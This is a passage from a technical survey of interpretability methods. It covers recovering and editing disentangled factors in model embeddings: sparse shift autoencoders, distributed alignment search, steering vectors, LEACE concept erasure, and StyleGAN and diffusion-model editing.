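| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlated languages | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
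| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The SSAE beats the public SAE in 15 of 16 comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Its largest lead, on correlated languages in Gemma, disappears in Pythia, where the scores are 0.71 and 0.70 and the variation between runs is much larger (0.07). For sycophancy, a linear readout can recover the factor in both models, since the probe scores almost perfectly. No single SSAE coordinate comes close, so labels are still useful where they exist.

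The word pairs are also a weak test of the theorem's main claim. The language and gender sets have only one varying factor, so there is no other factor to confuse it with. Each pair in the correlated set changes one factor, as do two-thirds of the pairs in the mixed set. A harder set combines ten shapes, ten colours and ten objects, which the researchers count as 135 factors, one for each possible switch between two values. The theorem does not apply to this set because the 135 directions cannot be linearly independent. For example, red to blue plus blue to green equals red to green. Ten values give at most nine independent differences, so the three attributes together give at most 27.

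The number of coordinates also affects MCC. When it equalled the number of varying factors, MCC was 0.99 on the four word sets and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. With more coordinates, MCC fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, but steering became more accurate. The paper concludes that a higher MCC does not always mean better steering, contrary to its expectation that the two rise together. One possible reason is that MCC is lower when a factor is spread over several coordinates, even though one of them may still point in the right direction.

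### Steering experiments

The paper tests steering on held-out pairs that differ in one factor, measuring the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual results. SSAEs did best, especially on the mixed and correlated sets. The paper describes this measure both as comparing the steering vector with the actual difference between the embeddings and as comparing the steered embedding with the target embedding. A high score is much easier to get under the second description, since an embedding may be close to its target before any steering.

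An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, whereas vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was highest at the last of the 32 layers and almost as high around layers 13 to 15.

To steer generated text, the researchers used Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They picked the SSAE column that best matched the gender labels and added it to the last token's embedding at Gemma's last layer, then had Gemma continue prompts about professions that it associates with men. Female pronouns began to dominate at a strength of about 1, while the public SAE needed stronger edits. Across nine continuations, three for each of three prompts, the number that were mainly female rose from zero without steering to two at strength 0.5, six at strength 1 and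 nine at strength 2.

The printed continuations also suggest a side effect that pronoun counts miss. For a prompt about a chief executive making an announcement, the three unsteered continuations concern a temporary shutdown, job cuts and a new vision for healthcare. In nine of the 12 steered continuations, the chief executive resigns, retires or steps down. "Her resignation" may be an easy way to fit a female pronoun after "announced", or the direction may carry an association between women and leaving such posts. Either way, the edit changed more than gender in this small sample. The researchers leave large-scale evaluation to future work. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, by Mueller, Lee and colleagues, tests interpretability methods on several factors at once, including sentiment and tense.

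### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search finds axes by editing embeddings and checking the network's output, so it does not need pairs of similar texts. Geiger and colleagues describe it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024). The user first states a hypothesis about which variable the network uses and how the output depends on it. The search then learns a rotation R of the embeddings while the network's own weights stay fixed:

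1. Take two inputs, called the base and the source, and compute their embeddings at one layer.
2. Multiply both embeddings by R.
3. Replace the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

Suppose the base is a positive sentence in the present tense (s = 1, t = 0) and the source is a neutral sentence in the past tense (s = 0, t = 1). Their embeddings in the running example are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the hypothesis concerns only tense, the network should treat the base as a past-tense sentence after the swap. Swapping the second raw coordinate gives (1, 0.8). The reading directions then return t = 1, as required, but s = 0.4, so the edit has also made the sentence less positive. The search would not detect this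 because its labels cover only tense.

If the labels also require sentiment to stay the same, no rotation can succeed unless the rest of the network ignores the resulting error in the embedding. The swapped axis would have to be perpendicular to a, so that the source's sentiment is not copied, and parallel to b, so that the edit changes only tense. No axis can be both, because a and b are not perpendicular. Swapping with a and b as the axes gives the correct embedding, (1.6, 0.8).

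The search needs an expected output for every combination of base and source, which usually means knowing the variable's value in each input. Success on new combinations is good evidence that the swapped coordinates control the output as predicted. But it does not guarantee that the axes are unique, or that they isolate the variable from factors the expected outputs do not test.

### Data required and guarantees given

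| Method | Data | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs differing in one known factor | Matched inputs for each factor | Linear encoding, nothing else changes | That factor's writing direction, up to scale |
| iVAE | Domain labels | Independent factors within domains, enough suitable changes between domains | One coordinate per factor, up to order and a separate change in each |
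| Filtered data | Collections selected for one factor's value | Linear encoding | The concepts' subspaces, up to a linear map |
| Pairs sharing unknown factors | Unlabelled pairs, number of changed factors | Independent factors, invertible smooth mapping | One coordinate per factor, up to order and a separate change in each |
| Actions | Inputs before and after each action | Linear encoding, actions whose effects overlap in one factor | Each factor's writing direction, up to scale |
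| Sparse shift autoencoder | Unlabelled pairs | Linear encoding, no more varying factors than dimensions, varied and continuous changes | Writing directions, up to order and scale |
| Distributed alignment search | Expected output for each swap | A correct hypothesis about the variable | None, but a direct test of control over the output |

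## What a targeted edit needs beyond recovered coordinates

Several of the methods above recover a factor's writing direction, at least up to scale. The standard for an edit that uses it, as stated earlier, is that the edited embedding should equal the one the network would compute for the altered input. To state this exactly, let c be the list of factor values behind an input g(c), and let f(g(c)) be the embedding. An edit φ meant to raise factor k by λ is correct if, for every c,

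φ(f(g(c))) = f(g(c + λe_k)),

where e_k is a list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues, who introduced the sparse shift autoencoder, use this as their definition of a steering function.

Sometimes no function of the embedding can make the intended edit. Suppose the embedding were s², the square of sentiment. Texts with s = 1 and s = −1 would share the embedding 1, but raising sentiment by 1 should give 4 for the first text and 0 for the second. No function can map the same embedding to both values. If factors enter the embedding additively, a correct edit always exists, even under superposition: to raise a factor by λ, add λ times its writing direction.

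Even after the factors are recovered, an edit can fail because the user adds the wrong vector, because the factors depend on one another, because later layers use the edited direction for several purposes, or because the edit is too large.

### Adding the reading direction

In the running example, adding the reading direction u = (1, −0.75) to an embedding raises sentiment by u·u = 1.56 and changes tense by v·u = −0.94. Adding the writing direction a = (1, 0) raises sentiment by 1 and leaves tense unchanged.

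The size of this side effect depends on which embedding the network happened to learn. The second network described earlier makes the same predictions but has the embedding (s, t). Its reading direction for sentiment is (1, 0), and adding that changes only sentiment. Adding the reading direction therefore has different effects in the two networks, while adding the writing direction has the same effect in both. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat these two networks as the same, only the writing direction gives a well-defined edit.

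The covariance matrix of the embeddings converts one direction into the other if the factors are uncorrelated. With variance 1 for both factors, it is the matrix AAᵀ computed earlier, here called Σ, and

Σ⁻¹a = u and Σu = a.

Let a and b be the directions that change sentiment and tense in an embedding, u and v the directions that measure them, and Σ the covariance of the embeddings. If the two factors have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, then Σ⁻¹a = 1.33u − 0.67v, which measures a mixture of both factors. Similarly, Σu = a + 0.5b, so moving an embedding along Σu changes both.

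### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) looks for a conversion that does not depend on correlations in running text. It works at the last layer of a language model, where the scores are dot products with the token vectors. The paper calls two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Language (English or French) and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable.

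Suppose the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is parallel to the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man". This shared direction is a reading direction for gender. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are a positive multiple of the embedding's dot product with the reading direction. The writing direction for gender must have a positive dot product with the reading direction and a zero dot product with the differences for all concepts separable from gender. Adding the writing direction to the embedding raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but leaves the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, because those depend only on the embedding's dot product with the capitalisation difference. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* calls this property causal selectivity.

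A causal inner product measures angles so that the token differences of separable concepts are perpendicular. It has the form xᵀMy, and multiplying a reading direction by M gives the writing direction. To find M, Park and colleagues assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary has uncorrelated values for separable concepts. Knowing that the word is French, for example, does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption determines M up to one free scale per concept. With all scales set to 1, M is the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors.

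In the example, suppose each token has the vector pu + qv, where p and q are the token's own sentiment and tense. The token's score is then h·(pu + qv) = sp + tq. If p and q are uncorrelated with variance 1 across the vocabulary, the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by u gives a. If p and q instead have a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.33a − 0.67b, and an edit along it lowers tense by half a unit for each unit of sentiment gained. Computing the covariance over the vocabulary avoids the correlations of running text, but the vocabulary may have correlations of its own.

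Park and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical. Word pairs for the same concept gave roughly parallel differences, except for the relation between a thing and its part. They then edited the embeddings of prompts such as "Long live the" along the gender direction. The most likely next word was "king" without an edit, "Queen" at strength 0.1 and "queen" from strength 0.2. At strength 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely words. The odds of "King" over "king" barely changed, as the theorem predicts.

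Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence, because two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, with a typical cosine of only about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. The change in word odds supports the method better, since a wrong direction could have failed that test, but the test covers only the next word and the last layer.

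### When factors depend on one another

A correct edit is defined as one that raises one factor and holds the others fixed, which is not always possible when one factor affects another. For example, heating a resistor raises its resistance. An edit that changes only the temperature therefore describes a resistor that does not exist, while an edit that also raises the resistance changes two factors and does not meet the definition.

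The same problem arises in text. Changing only the tense of "She leaves tomorrow" to the past gives "She left tomorrow". A user would probably prefer "She left yesterday", where the adverb changes too. But in collections like the holiday reviews described earlier, where tense is correlated with sentiment, a user who changes a review's tense wouldn't want its sentiment to change. The recovered coordinates show that the two factors are correlated in both cases, but not whether changing one should change the other.

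Common estimation methods can determine whether an edit to sentiment also changes tense, even if the user never considers the question. When the factors are correlated, the difference between the mean embeddings of positive and negative texts contains some of b, so steering along it changes tense along with sentiment. Steering along a holds tense fixed.

### Later layers with several uses for a factor

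A correct edit to one coordinate can still change more than the intended property of the output. Suppose s encodes sentiment and t encodes tense, with t = 0 for present and t = 1 for past. One unit in a later layer promotes cheerful words in proportion to s, while another computes max(0, s + t − 1) and adds exclamation marks in proportion to the result. Raising s from 0 to 1 has no effect on the second unit in a present-tense sentence. In a past-tense sentence, it raises that unit's output from 0 to 1, so the text also gains exclamation marks.

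The edited embedding is still the one that a real positive past-tense sentence would have. A correct edit makes the network respond as it would to the altered input, including any associations it has learned. In the earlier steering test on biographies, chief executives whose gender was changed to female also tended to resign. If the model writes about women executives that way, even a perfect gender edit would produce the resignations. Preventing them would require changing the later layers or making a second edit to compensate.

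The theorem of Park and colleagues rules out such effects for the next word because only dot products follow the last layer. At inner layers, recovering the writing direction gives no comparable guarantee about the output. Even when the edit is made at the last layer, the model uses the changed word to predict the rest of the text.

### Edits that leave the range of the data

If tense is 0 or 1 in all texts, adding 5b produces an embedding with a tense of 5 or 6. The later layers were never trained on such embeddings, and the relation h = sa + tb has support only for values that occur. If a recovery method determines directions only up to scale, the user has to find a suitable strength by trial.

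Correlated factors reduce the range of safe edits. If sentiment and tense each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of sentiment among texts of the same tense is only 0.44, so raising sentiment by 1 with tense fixed moves it 2.3 standard deviations. When a factor's values lie on a curve, edits can fail even at ordinary strengths. If the circle of weekdays described earlier has radius 1 and evenly spaced days, adding the step from Monday to Tuesday to the embedding for Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the centre, where no day lies.

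In language models, an edit often changes only one token's embedding. Later layers combine the embeddings of all tokens, so they may receive a last-token embedding that represents the text as positive and earlier ones that represent it as negative. No input would produce this combination, even if each embedding is normal on its own.

### Many vectors with the same effect

All of this assumes that the user wants the true writing direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector. Adding αv to an inner embedding changes the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the embedding. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the logits equally under this approximation.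 A nonzero v₀ exists whenever the rank of J is smaller than the embedding's dimension, and any multiple of it also works, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

For instance, if the running example had a third coordinate that the rest of the network ignored, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would have the same effect on the output, but only the first would be the writing direction for sentiment.

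The proof has two gaps. It treats J as a single matrix, but J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ has to satisfy J(x)v₀ = 0 for every prompt x. J also has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so it may well have full rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on its effective rank, which ignores directions with small but nonzero effects.

They tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector v was the mean difference between embeddings of 50 contrasting prompt pairs. They added random vectors of length 1 perpendicular to v, generated text from 100 new prompts, and scored it with automatic classifiers. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two mean scores divided by their standard deviation, where values below 0.2 count as negligible.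 With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50, the averages for single traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

In these results, random additions of length 1 rarely change the trait, but this does not mean they have no effect. A random direction among thousands is unlikely to have much to do with formality, and a vector of length 1 may be small compared with v. In a separate test across topics and genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on ordinary prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores, but greater variance should lower d, because d divides by the standard deviation.

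The paper's logit measurements, made with an added vector of the same length as v, are the strongest evidence against inertness. The table gives distances between sets of logits for four of the ten cases.

| Model and trait | No steering → v | v → v plus added vector | v → random vector instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
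| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

An inert vector would give 0 in the third column. Across all five traits, the added vector moved Qwen's logits 85–105% as far as steering did, and Llama's 54–84% as far. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the third column is always smaller than the fourth, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry alone explains this, because replacing v by a random vector of equal length changes the embedding by about √2 times that length. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and Qwen's ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

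They also estimate that 94% of Llama's dimensions and 86–88% of Qwen's are inert, based on the number of directions in which embeddings vary noticeably. They acknowledge that they have not verified that later layers ignore the remaining directions. The estimate used 200 prompts, so if each supplied one embedding, the measured rank could not exceed 199 in any model. The percentages also do not match the paper's formula, which gives about 99% for Llama's reported ranks of 57–63 out of 4,096 dimensions.

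### Control or only interpretation

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the limitation is "representational, not functional", meaning that steering still works but does not show what a direction represents. This is true for a component that has no effect on any prompt at any strength, because leaving it in the vector does no harm and control then does not need a unique basis.

A component that seems inert can still harm control. In the running example, adding 0.64u = a − 0.6b raises sentiment exactly as much as adding a does, but it also lowers tense by 0.6. A sentiment classifier cannot distinguish the two vectors, so adding a reading direction is a case of non-identifiability if sentiment is the only output measured. A test that varies tense would distinguish them.

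A component can also have no effect under small edits but change the output under large ones. Many networks divide an embedding by its length. If the embedding is (1.6, 0.8, 0) and the weights ignore the third coordinate, a tiny change in that coordinate has no first-order effect on the length or the output. Setting it to 5 increases the length from 1.79 to 5.31, so the division shrinks the sentiment and tense signals in the first two coordinates to about a third of their size.

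A conference abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists assumptions that would restore identifiability: independence, sparsity, validation in several environments and consistency across layers. The full paper says its experiments do not test whether constraints such as independence or sparsity would help.

### LEACE

Some edits need only one factor's labels and come with a guarantee. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which removes a labelled factor from embeddings. For a yes-or-no factor Z, let μ be the mean embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and c the vector of covariances between each coordinate and Z. The edit is

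r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

If sentiment and tense are uncorrelated in the example, c is parallel to a and Σ⁻¹c is parallel to u. The formula therefore uses u to measure sentiment and subtracts it along a, leaving h − sa = tb. Computing both directions requires no tense labels. Projecting out the probe direction u would instead leave (t + 0.6s)b, so the tense coordinate would still contain sentiment.

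After the edit, no linear predictor b + Wx of the label achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. This condition, called linear guardedness, holds exactly when every class has the same mean embedding, or equivalently when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. Equal means suffice because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each embedding with its class mean cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means are equal, the predictor's output after this replacement is the same for every input, so its original loss was no lower than that of the best constant prediction.

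Among all edits of the form Ph + b that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings. The same edit is optimal for every inner product, so it does not depend on how angles and lengths are defined. The guarantee covers only linear predictors at the edited layer, on the data used to fit the edit. Because later layers are nonlinear, the paper also applies LEACE at each layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

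Information about sentiment can remain after the edit. Suppose sentiment s and tense t are each 1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.5. LEACE subtracts s(a + 0.5b) and leaves (t − 0.5s)b. The remaining coordinate is 0.5 or −1.5 for positive texts and 1.5 or −0.5 for negative ones. Both groups have mean 0, as LEACE guarantees, but a nonlinear classifier can recover sentiment perfectly from the four values. Even a linear score with a hand-set threshold at 0 classifies 75% of texts correctly. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Before the edit, tense alone would allow the same accuracy.

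Anyone who also knows the tense can recover sentiment with a threshold. Among past-tense texts, the remaining coordinate is 0.5 for positive texts and 1.5 for negative ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for associated yes-or-no factors. Suppose an edit hides sentiment from linear predictors both in the whole collection and within each tense. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean of some linear score among past and present texts. The mean scores of positive and negative texts then differ by

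(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of past-tense texts among positive and negative texts. In the example these are 0.75 and 0.25. The difference has to be zero, so m₁ = m₀, and no linear predictor can detect tense either.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on embeddings from four image networks and 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four networks, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute. They also tried to erase the presence of a chest tube from chest X-ray embeddings while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, which is strongly associated with the tube. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. If patients with the same diagnosis were not compared, the erasure could seem to have worked, because an attacker using only the edited embeddings did worse at detecting the tube than someone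 who knew only the diagnosis.

Their alternative removes the differences between group means within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear predictors had lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. In the sentiment example, it would leave a coordinate that depends on tense alone. A reader could still guess sentiment from tense, and whether that counts as a failure depends on whether sentiment should follow tense.

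## Editing image generators along single factors

The side effects of an edit are easy to see in an image generator's output. A researcher can generate a face, change one coordinate inside the network, and generate the face again from the same random numbers. The new face might smile as intended but also look ten years older. Classifiers for attributes such as age or glasses can measure such changes over thousands of pairs of images.

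### StyleGAN's internal spaces

Much of this work used StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In such a network, a generator turns random vectors into images while a second network learns to tell the images from photographs. StyleGAN's generator works in three steps:

1. It draws a vector z of 512 numbers from a standard Gaussian. The space of these vectors is called Z.
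2. A mapping network of eight layers turns z into another vector of 512 numbers, w, in a space called W.
3. At every layer of the part that draws the picture, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns w into style parameters. Each parameter adjusts one channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. The space of all style parameters is called S, or StyleSpace.

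Researchers also use a space called W+, in which each of the 18 layers receives its own w. In StyleGAN2, the later version used in most of the work below, W+ has 9,216 dimensions and S has 9,088 for images 1,024 pixels wide.

The mapping network from z to w is nonlinear, so the same step in z can affect two faces differently. Changing one coordinate of w can alter the style parameters of every layer, while changing one coordinate in W+ can alter those of only one layer. Changing one coordinate of S rescales a single channel.

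No term in StyleGAN's training objective rewards disentanglement, but Karras and colleagues explain why W can be less entangled than Z. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Every region of Z has some probability under the Gaussian, so the generator has to bend the map from Z to attributes to avoid producing long-haired men. A straight line in Z may then change sex and hair length together. The distribution of w has no prescribed shape, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues suggest that training favours this because the generator can produce realistic images more easily from a disentangled vector.

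"A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks" tested whether attributes are easier to separate in W, the mapping network's output space, than in Z, the input latent space. It fitted a linear boundary for each of 40 attributes and measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once the side of the boundary was known. On the combined score, where lower is better, a traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z and StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator gave 6.52 in W but 170.29 in Z. The results support the explanation that the mapping network makes attributes easier to separate linearly in W, but the experiment tests only whether a linear readout exists for each attribute.

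### Labelled boundaries, principal components and weights

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used labels to find a direction for each attribute. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with an attribute classifier, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. They then trained a linear classifier on 70% of these and edited faces by moving their latent vectors perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary.

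The perpendicular to a boundary is a reading direction, so moving along it can change other attributes. Shen and colleagues correct for this by projection, moving along n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the unit perpendiculars for two attributes. This leaves the second attribute's linear score unchanged. In the running example, the unit reading directions for sentiment and tense are (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1), so the formula gives (0.8, 0), which is parallel to a, the writing direction for sentiment. The method therefore turns a reading direction into a writing direction, if the user has a boundary for every attribute that could interfere.

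In an older generator, gender, age and glasses were correlated in both the training photographs and the generated faces, and the angles between their boundaries reflected these correlations. The generator had learned them from the photographs, so making a face older without projection also tended to make it male. In StyleGAN's W space, almost all boundaries were perpendicular to each other, so projection changed little. Age edits still added glasses, which shows that perpendicular boundaries don't guarantee that an edit changes only one attribute.

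In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) sampled many vectors w, computed their principal components, and looked at what each component changed, all without labels. Some components changed several attributes at once, but applying them to only certain layers often reduced this. The second component changed both head rotation and gender, but it changed mostly rotation when applied to only the first three layers.

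*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) introduced a method, usually called *SeFa*, that finds editing directions without labels or samples. If a layer computes its styles as Mw plus a constant, a step n in W changes them by Mn. SeFa picks the unit vectors n that change the styles most, which are the eigenvectors of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalues.

Principal components and SeFa's eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so neither method could return both a and b in the running example. Härkönen and colleagues also report that the principal coordinates in W are nearly independent and non-Gaussian. Independent component analysis can use the remaining dependence. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) report in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* that this method gave better and less entangled edits than principal components.

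### StyleSpace

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) compared the spaces using the DCI scores described earlier. The researchers generated 500,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, and scored each face with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that more than 5% of faces had and more than 5% lacked. For each attribute, they took only the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, then trained the probes on half of these faces and tested them on the other half.

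For W+, new faces were generated with a random w at every layer. These faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough among them to use.

| Test | Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces | Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary faces | W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary faces | S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
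| Random w at each layer | W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Random w at each layer | S | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The comparison with W may overstate S's advantage. For ordinary faces, each of S's 9,088 coordinates is a linear mixture of W's 512 coordinates plus a constant, and Joshi and colleagues showed in stress tests that adding mixtures can by itself raise the disentanglement score. The comparison with W+ is fairer because W+ and S are almost the same size, and S still scores higher, though by a smaller margin.

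S probably has this advantage because each of its coordinates acts on one channel. The generator then applies nonlinear functions to each channel separately, so rotating the coordinates of S would generally change the image, and training can favor these axes over rotated ones. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute the entanglement of W+ to each of its coordinates affecting the styles of a whole layer.

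#### Matching channels to attributes

To find the channel for an attribute such as grey hair, Wu and colleagues collected faces that have it. They measured how far each face's style parameters were from the average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. For each channel, they then divided the absolute value of the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences across the examples. A high ratio means that the channel differs from the average by a similar amount across the examples.

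They ranked channels in this way for 26 attributes, with 1,000 examples each, and inspected the top 30 by eye. For 16 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute cleanly, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel did so. In a test on three attributes with only 20 examples, the top five included a correct channel more than 92% of the time if the search covered only channels that act on the relevant part of the face.

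Another method started from regions of the image instead of attributes. It computed which pixels each channel affects most and compared them with the outlines of regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. Of the 6,048 channels that control feature maps in the face model, 1,871 (31%) acted consistently on one region. Four channels for the ear separately controlled its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. Only 15.3% of channels in a car generator and 7.8% in a bedroom generator acted consistently on one region, so FFHQ's carefully aligned faces may be an unusually favourable case.

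### Attribute dependency

DCI measures how well coordinates predict attributes, so Wu and colleagues introduced a separate measure of what an edit changes. Attribute dependency (AD) takes four steps:

1. Choose generated faces that show little of the target attribute.
2. Edit each face until the target classifier's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, has changed by a set amount.
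3. Measure how far the logits of all other attributes moved, each in units of its standard deviation over generated faces.
4. Average these changes to get mean-AD, or take the largest to get max-AD, and average the result over the faces.

For example, if adding grey hair moves the logits for glasses, wrinkles and beard by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations, mean-AD over these three is 0.2 and max-AD is 0.4. The formula in *StyleSpace Analysis* omits the absolute values, so opposite changes would cancel. *SC2GAN* (2023), which uses the measure to test a correction for correlated GAN spaces, includes them.

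Wu and colleagues compared their single-channel edits with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace on 3,000 faces, changing the target logit by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. To measure how much the logits vary without an edit, they also regenerated the faces with only the fine random detail changed. The single-channel edits had the lowest mean-AD at every strength for all three attributes tested (gender, grey hair and lipstick).

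All three attributes are among the 16 with a clean channel, so the comparison doesn't cover the harder cases. The procedure also discards a face if no edit strength reaches the required change, so failed edits aren't counted. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) left StyleSpace out of its AD comparison for gender and age because its edits succeeded too rarely. For glasses, StyleSpace had a lower AD than that paper's own method, since it changed only channels that act on the eye area. An edit that changes other attributes very little can therefore also be weak on its target. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) proposes dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the others, because AD varies with the strength of the edit.

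The classifiers are entangled too. A lipstick classifier may miss lipstick on a man, and a grey-hair classifier may miss grey hair on a woman. Wu and colleagues therefore use changes in logits instead of yes-or-no answers. This only reduces the problem, because a classifier that uses gender as evidence of lipstick can register a change in lipstick when only the gender has changed.

### Entanglements inherited from photographs

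Wu and colleagues' attribute search found no clean channel for the other ten of the 26 attributes. Most of the ten are correlated with something else in FFHQ, such as high cheekbones with smiling and big lips with skin colour. Some are arguably combinations of other attributes rather than factors. Youth, for example, had no channel of its own, though wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each did. The search also missed separate channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, which the region-based method found.

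GANSpace edits show the same kind of correlation outside faces. Making a car sportier moved it to an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or city streets, a pattern Härkönen and colleagues would expect in marketing photographs. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some edits had little or no effect where the combination was rare. For example, the direction for wrinkles aged adults but hardly changed children. This is the problem of missing combinations again, and better axes cannot solve it if the generator never learned to draw the combination.

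Editing a real photograph is harder because the user first has to find a vector that reproduces it. Wu and colleagues found that searching in S gave the most accurate copies but the least natural-looking edits, and the reverse was true in W. S has 9,088 free coordinates, so the search can find combinations of styles that never occurred in the generator's training, and later edits then start from those combinations.

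### Diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step a network predicts the noise to remove, usually with the help of a text prompt. A flow model instead predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. Neither has a single vector w that determines the whole picture, so researchers have edited the embedding of the prompt, the inner embeddings at each step, the predicted velocity, or the network's weights.

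#### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, edit the weights. For a weight matrix W₀, a slider learns a low-rank change BA, the product of two thin matrices, and the edited network uses W₀ + αBA. The user sets the strength α. In training, the target for an age slider is the original model's noise prediction for "person" plus a multiple of

Σ_p [noise(old, p) − noise(young, p)],

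where p runs over attributes to preserve, such as names of races. Each difference compares two prompts that name the same race, so race should largely cancel, as shared factors do in paired embeddings. The slider stays off during the first denoising steps, which fix the layout.

In a test on 2,500 images, the age slider's interference score, the share of images in which race or gender changed, was 0.10. The score was 0.36 without the preserved attributes and 0.19 without the low-rank constraint. The slider also changed age more than Prompt-to-Prompt, a method that edits the prompt and reuses the model's attention patterns, while altering the image less overall. The slider explicitly preserves only the attributes that someone lists. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge the remaining side effects and would like an automatic way to choose what to preserve.

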